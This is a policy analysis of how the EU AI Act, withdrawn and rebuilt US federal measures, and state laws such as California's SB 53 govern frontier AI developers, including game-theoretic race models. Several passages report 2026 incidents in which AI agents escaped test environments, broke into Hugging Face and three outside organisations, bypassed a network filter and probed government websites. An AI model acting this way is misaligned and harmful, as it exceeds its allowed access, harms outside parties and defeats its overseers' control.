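*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The largest Chinese developers were not on the list the Commission published in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright chapter an overreach and thought other requirements would harm innovation.

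Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on at least one measure, outside testing. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not state who must carry them out, and the firm requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has nonetheless described outside testing as an obligation under the Act, in remarks that appear in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

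Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from the Act. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's, and warn that it may receive more requests for information and access. The Commission gives signatories some credit for their commitments when it sets fines. The AI Office also planned to work especially closely with signatories during the first year to help them comply, EUbusiness reported.

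xAI's partial signature means that it follows the Code on systemic risk, and it has to prove its compliance on copyright and transparency some other way. This suits a company that objects mostly to rules about training data. For someone outside Europe who is worried about dangerous capabilities, xAI's promise on safety covers the same ground as OpenAI's.

### From information request to fine

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If these are not enough, it has the following powers.

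| Step | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Obtain the provider's documentation and anything else necessary to assess compliance | It must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
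| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, or safeguards against a systemic risk | For safeguards, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

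EU officials can evaluate a model even if its developer has no office in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, they can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so they can test a Californian model from Brussels. They must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The article does not let them search the developer's offices in California. Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' briefings, describes a power to inspect premises, but it applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not to the models themselves.

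*Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 whenever necessary and appropriate, but it oddly omits Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks. If a developer has failed to do this properly, the Commission needs an evaluation and a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request specific safeguards. It can, however, make safeguards binding if the developer offers them.

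The European Commission's *Article 101* permits the Commission to fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, including Article 55, even if it has not first requested corrective measures. The article also permits fines for ignoring a request, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

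For a company with €20 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million, even if little of that revenue comes from Europe. The €15 million limit applies to companies with revenue below €500 million, which may include a start-up with a very capable model and few sales. A fine could be hard to collect from a company with no property in the Union. A market restriction avoids this problem because it cuts the developer off from its European customers. It works best against a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

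### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, but accounts differ on their date and legal force. Mätzler, a lawyer at a firm that represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were sent on 24 August and titled "Simple request for information". The briefing on Mondaq says they were sent on 29 August and calls them "formal, legally binding requests".

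The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the EU had already sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Another batch may have gone out on 29 August, but it would not have been the first.

The disagreement about whether the August requests were binding probably comes from the word "simple". According to the Mondaq briefing, for certain AI systems the AI Office can send either a simple request, which the company need not answer, or a formal decision, which carries stronger penalties. The European Commission's *Article 91*, which covers models, does not make this distinction. It says that the developer or its representative "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 makes failure to do so grounds for a fine. If the August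 requests were made under Article 91, the developers had to answer them, even though they were called "simple".

The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent separate questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had neither published a sufficiently detailed training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received the safety questions. Virkkunen said in November that these companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers.

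### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By then the AI Office had two specific incidents to ask about. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or visiting websites. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude real internet access instead of the intended simulation.

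In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

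Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the office still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. If so, a five-day reporting deadline does little good in those cases, because it starts only when the developer learns of the incident.

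KultureGeek reported that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under these rules.

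### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

A formal case would have to address the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the rules cover a model that escapes its testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the question.

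The case against the Commission is that a developer testing an unreleased model in its own data centre has not placed it on the Union market, so the exclusion applies. On this view, the break-ins are a matter for criminal law and for the countries where they happened, most obviously the United States.

The Commission can cite Article 55 in response, which expressly includes risks from a model's "development". That word would have little effect if the exclusion covered everything before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle also starts with its main training run, and providers are expected to manage systemic risk throughout it. Bloomberg's sources described a similar argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

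The matter could be easier to settle if the model was already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it. The exclusion would then not apply, because it covers only activity before a model reaches the market. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather reliable data. That definition describes a planned trial better than an accidental escape, but a court might still hesitate to let a developer call a test a simulation after its agents had attacked a real company.

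Whether Article 55 covers development affects people outside Europe more than most questions about the Act's scope. If it does, the EU can require an American company to secure its tests before any model is on sale, which protects possible victims in every country. If it does not, the EU's influence begins at release, and only the home country can supervise the tests. The Commission's questions about which incidents affected Europe suggest that it wants a connection to the Union in either case.

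### Developers' declarations and the AI Office's staff

Much of the system depends on what developers report about themselves. A company calculates its own training computation and notifies the Commission when it expects to cross the threshold. It writes its own risk tiers, runs most of its own tests and decides whether the results are acceptable. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others criticise this reliance on self-reporting and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results.

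The Commission can now check some of these claims by running its own evaluations, and developers risk a fine if they mislead it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Companies that build products on a model have a legal right to complain about its provider. But these tools are better at exposing false statements than omissions. If a developer never ran the test that would have revealed a danger, outsiders may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

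Evaluations also need staff who can design and run them. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for firm enforcement, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

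Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 people work only on supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's compliance and safety teams, which also have other work, total 72 people. They would have 110 if every new post went to them.

Touzet proposed dealing with the shortage by concentrating on the developers with the most capable models. This is more realistic than it looks from the raw numbers, because there are only a few such companies and most of them have signed the Code. She argued that officials should not wait for a major incident, and that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. The Commission's publicly known actions in the first four months were information requests, the mildest of its formal powers.

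### American trade pressure

Almost every company that might face a large fine under these rules is American, and the US government treats European digital regulation as a trade dispute. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries that had digital taxes or regulations and to limit their access to American chips. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return.

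The threats continued as the AI Office gained its powers. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law for large platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported days before enforcement began. Bloomberg expected formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

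Such a threat changes the regulator's costs in the earlier comparison, not the developer's. A tariff on European cars could cost the EU far more than it would collect from a fine on an AI company, and carmakers would bear the cost of a decision about AI. Developers who expect the Commission to back down may also put less effort into complying, even if none of the law has been repealed.

It is hard to tell whether the pressure has had this effect. The Commission fined Google despite the threats, opened an investigation into X over its Grok chatbot under another digital law, and questioned American AI developers within a month of gaining the power to do so. But it has moved slowly from questions to formal cases. Fear of tariffs could explain this, but so could a small staff, an untested legal argument or the need to give companies time to reply. The EU's delay of its high-risk rules is also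 weak evidence, because the official reason was that technical standards were not ready and, according to Lawfare, the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The balance may have shifted after the American midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, EU leaders hoped that a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to work with Congress. But the tariff threats come from the White House, which Trump still controls.

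## What changed when the United States withdrew its federal rules?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main federal rule on frontier developers. President Biden had signed it on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only through powers Congress has given the government, and the next president can revoke it without Congress.

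### What Executive Order 14110 required

Most of the order gave tasks to agencies. The entry for it in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, is titled *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* and classes the order as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector. The main exception was section 4.2, which used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence.

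*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These models had at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks that posed a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. The order set thresholds based on computing power, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

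| Who had to report | Interim threshold | Contents of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Current and planned training and its security; who holds the weights and how they protect them; results of safety tests and any measures taken |
| Developer of a model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | The same |
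| Owner of a large computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |

The general threshold was ten times the EU's. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens would just cross it, by the engineers' formula given earlier. A cluster just large enough to require reporting would need about 12 days at its full theoretical speed to do that much computation.

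The order required companies to report the results of red-teaming, or adversarial testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on how to do this testing. In the meantime, a company had to report "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication, but it had no results to report if it had run no such tests. Section 4.2 did not require developers to reach a particular result, add a safeguard, delay a release or publish anything. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks.

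The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the department proposed making this a standing regulation, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to AGORA's summary of the proposal, companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter. AGORA lists the rule as never finalised.

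Another unfinished part of the order directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The federal government would have learned about some training by foreign developers, but the rules would not have required those developers to make their models safer.

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another, and its section 5 told officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). With the revocation, the government gave up regular reports on large training runs before release. The revocation removed no legal duty to run tests, because Biden's order had not created one. The direct effect on people in other countries was even smaller, since the reports went to the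 Commerce Department and not to foreign regulators. At most, people abroad lost the possibility that an American official alarmed by a report might persuade a developer to change the model weights used both in the United States and abroad.

### The testing agreements that survived

The Biden administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, so they did not depend on the reporting duties that Trump revoked. The Commerce Department kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

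The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making a model's values match people's, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

This kind of pre-deployment testing can still help users abroad, for the same reason that testing under EU law can. But CAISI cannot make a company submit a model or delay its release. Its access depends on companies thinking that cooperation is worth the time, and they may stop cooperating if a rival skips the test and launches first.

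### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry about rivals mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

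A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams start with the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

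s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
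|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In these cases, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also grows when teams learn about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This is a problem for laws that require developers to publish test results, since rivals can read them too. Reports sent only to a government, as under Biden's order, avoid this problem.

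### A safety floor for one of two rivals

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but one is easy to add to their equations. The following table assumes two teams with no knowledge of capabilities and sets both μ and *e* to 1. A law then requires a minimum safety level of 0.8, either for team A alone or for both teams.

| | No floor | Floor for A only | Floor for both |
|---|---|---|---|
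| Safety of A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Safety of B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A's chance of winning | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| Expected value for A | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Expected value for B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Probability of disaster | 50% | 27% | 20% |

Even a safety floor that binds only A makes the world safer here, because A's caution gives B a lead and B uses part of it to take more precautions. But A now wins less often. It would do better if the law bound both teams, while B prefers a law that binds only A. A would therefore lobby for the same rule abroad and B would resist it, much as Vogel described for companies under strict American standards.

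The level of a safety floor matters as much as whom it binds. A floor below 0.5 would change nothing in this example, because both teams already exceed it. Biden's order set no minimum level of safety, so the race model gives little reason to expect that revoking it, by itself, made developers less careful. The model gives more reason to expect that effect when a government repeals a binding test or a limit on release.

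Under other assumptions, a minimum safety standard that binds only one developer can do less good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players who are always safe each expect 59 points. If one player is always unsafe and the other always safe, the unsafe player expects 121.6 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster, and the safe player gets 5.4. If a law forces one player to be safe, the other has reason to follow only if the chance of disaster is at least 51.5%. At 30%, the unregulated player would expect about 85 points from being unsafe, compared with 59 from being safe. The experiment also found that people who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A developer slowed down by a rule might therefore cut safety practices that the rule does not require.

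Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied limits on the speed of research instead of a safety floor. In his main scenario, three companies each put half their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one of them almost stops this research, its rivals cut their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the slower pace would cut the risk to 6%. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and assumed other inputs, so these are not forecasts. His results favour one-sided restraint less than the table above does, mainly because a failure at any company ruins all of them in his model, while only the winner can cause a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

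The danger may give rivals a reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which racing is stable at low risk, either racing or joint restraint can be stable at intermediate risk, and restraint but not racing is stable at high risk.

A badly placed minimum standard can also make a product less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one trade, with the two sharing revenue. If the law sets a weak standard only for the specialist, the model's developer can spend less on safety and rely on the specialist to meet the standard.

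For example, suppose each unit of safety in a product earns $2 million, which the two companies split equally, and adding *x* units costs either company *x*²/2 million dollars. Without a law, each adds one unit, so the product has two. If a law makes the specialist responsible for ensuring that the finished product has at least 1.8 units, whoever adds them, the developer adds nothing and the specialist spends $1.62 million to reach the minimum, keeping a small profit. The product's safety falls from 2 units to 1.8, while the developer's profit rises from $1.5 million to $1.8 million. These figures are invented and assume a fixed split. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split and found that the effect persists across a wide range of settings.

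This could happen if the US federal government required nothing of developers while Kenya set a modest standard for Nairobi firms that build on their models. Laufer and colleagues got the best results by regulating both the developer and the firm building on its model, but a host country can do this only if it has some power over the developer.

### The case for withdrawal

The Trump administration argues that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to burden developers with regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI similarly warned that AI development would move to countries with minimal oversight and that even modest compliance requirements could undermine national security by slowing progress. If development does move, a strict home country may end up with less influence over safety because less of the industry is there to regulate.

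*Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects the premise that every dollar spent on safety is a dollar lost to development, and says the idea that Chinese AI is unregulated is largely a myth. The argument that rules slow developers down was also weak against Biden's order in particular, because a company that has already tested its model loses little time by sending the results to the Commerce Department. The stronger objection was that NIST guidance and a permanent reporting rule could have led to heavier requirements.

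### Commitments that developers weakened

Three well-known cases after January 2025 fit the prediction that developers would lower their standards, but none involved a duty that Trump's revocation had removed.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. A Google product director told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a card about three weeks after the release. It had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for significant new models. That promise was separate from the executive order, which covered reports to the government, not the public.

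Google may have worried less about breaking a promise to the previous president once a new one took office. No public evidence shows this, and a rush to release the model is a simpler explanation. Whatever the reason, users abroad waited as long as Americans did.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

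This reasoning closely matches the race model, since the trigger is a competitor's conduct. But Anthropic's policy of October 2024, when Biden's order was still in force, already allowed the company to consider lower safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The timing of OpenAI's clause, three months after the revocation, is therefore weak evidence that the revocation caused it.

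Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 it had pledged to pause training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version of its policy dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reason was that a developer without a lead would fall behind if it stopped while others continued.

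The absence of a common federal rule is a plausible cause here. If the law had required every American developer to stop at the same point, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear its American rivals, though Chinese developers could still have continued. But no such law existed before January 2025 either, so the end of a reporting duty does not explain the change. It may reflect the federal government's failure to regulate over several years, and perhaps fading hope that it would.

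### The pauses of 2026

Developers also held back when no law required it. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in "Path to Astra". OpenAI wanted stronger controls in place before it continued. It had recently traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents and had warned that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra.

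In a 31 August post on improving its alignment and security work, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI did so because an agent had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

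The withdrawal of the federal rules did not cause these pauses, but the pauses are evidence against the claim that developers without such rules will never slow down. They better fit the prediction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, since the companies stopped after incidents that made the danger hard to dismiss. Each company was also fixing its own failure, which is different from slowing down for the common good. A developer whose agents are breaking into other people's computers risks lawsuits and criminal investigation under laws that have nothing to do with AI, and it may also lose customers.

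The pauses were also limited in ways that a binding rule need not be. The companies decided what to stop, when to resume and how much to disclose, and they acted only after outsiders had been harmed or exposed to harm. They also had no assurance that rivals would pause. In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated restraint. He proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. His call is consistent with dropping the promise if he believes that a pause works only when competitors join it.

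### Federal oversight returns in voluntary form

The administration began to rebuild federal testing before the summer's incidents. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Trump administration priorities.

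By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what the underlying model could do. The new agreements also allow tests in classified environments. CAISI gained access to more companies than its predecessor had, even though the 2023 order had been revoked. It also runs its own tests, which the order had not guaranteed because it asked for companies' own results.

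On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells officials to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. These partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure, may get the model well before the public launch.

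Participation is voluntary, and section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly or the review is too short. A model that could help make a biological weapon but had modest cyber skills might not be covered, whereas Biden's order included both dangers. The administration used compulsion elsewhere, issuing an export-control directive to Anthropic in the same month and trying to displace state AI laws.

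The benefits of this scheme may also be less likely to reach other countries than those of an ordinary capability test. Early access for trusted partners gives only selected organisations time to repair their software before attackers can use the model. Under Section 2 of the order, officials should help American hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others, with cybersecurity tools. A hospital in Kenya could face the same attackers without advance warning.

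The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, signed it with Trump. As Gan describes it, each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
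- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

On paper, these measures go further than Biden's order did because they include outside checks. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, accepted them. But the accord sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish the audits, so foreign regulators and customers may never learn what the auditors found.

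The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop their models, which is Gan's main criticism. In his scenario, if audits led all three companies to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on research speed as well, it would fall to about 4%. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, including that the companies gain nothing from using computing power to serve customers, which makes it easier for them to shift that power into research.

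The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns because they are competitors. An agreement among them to slow down could face similar objections. They accept in their text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Congress could then require the audits and attach penalties, but Gan points out that each company would still choose its own speed.

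## Can American states stand in for federal law?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier developers, but three states have. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None sets a common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

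### How a state law reaches a model used worldwide

A state that regulates an AI company can affect the models that company offers worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Each tests the same weights that it later offers in Texas and Kenya, so it can't easily follow its safety framework for Californians alone.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses for training, and does not mention where the company is based or sells its models. Courts would have to decide how far the law reaches a foreign company with few ties to California. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, is more explicit and covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A Chinese developer that sold API access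 to a bank in Manhattan would meet that condition. An American developer that moved to Texas would still meet it unless it gave up its customers in New York.

The US Constitution limits how far a state may burden commerce elsewhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The ruling helps the states, but it concerned goods sold in California and does not settle how courts would treat state rules on how AI models are developed.

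The laws in California and New York also cover harm to people abroad. They define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The victims can be anywhere, so a developer whose model could help someone start an epidemic in Nairobi has to treat that risk as it would treat one in Los Angeles. The EU's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, depends partly on the effect on the EU market.

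### California's law and its stricter predecessor

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 53 does not set its own start date, so California's general rule applies. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) both give the effective date as 1 January 2026.

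Lawmakers softened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm.

SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it:

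- sets and tests for thresholds of dangerous capability;
- decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release or extensive internal use;
- uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased weights from theft;
- manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

The developer must also comply with this framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the developer chooses what to promise and can change it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. Even if the pledge had been part of the framework Anthropic published under the law, the company could have dropped it by explaining why.

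A large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Both may put the information in a model card and leave out trade secrets or details that could endanger security. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California's text is clearer on internal use than the EU's, whose position on models that have not reached the market is less certain.

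SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These employees may learn of a danger to people abroad long before any foreign regulator does.

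### Which incidents developers must report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident would probably have been reportable in California only if it met the criteria for deception, injured someone or caused damage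 on a catastrophic scale. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

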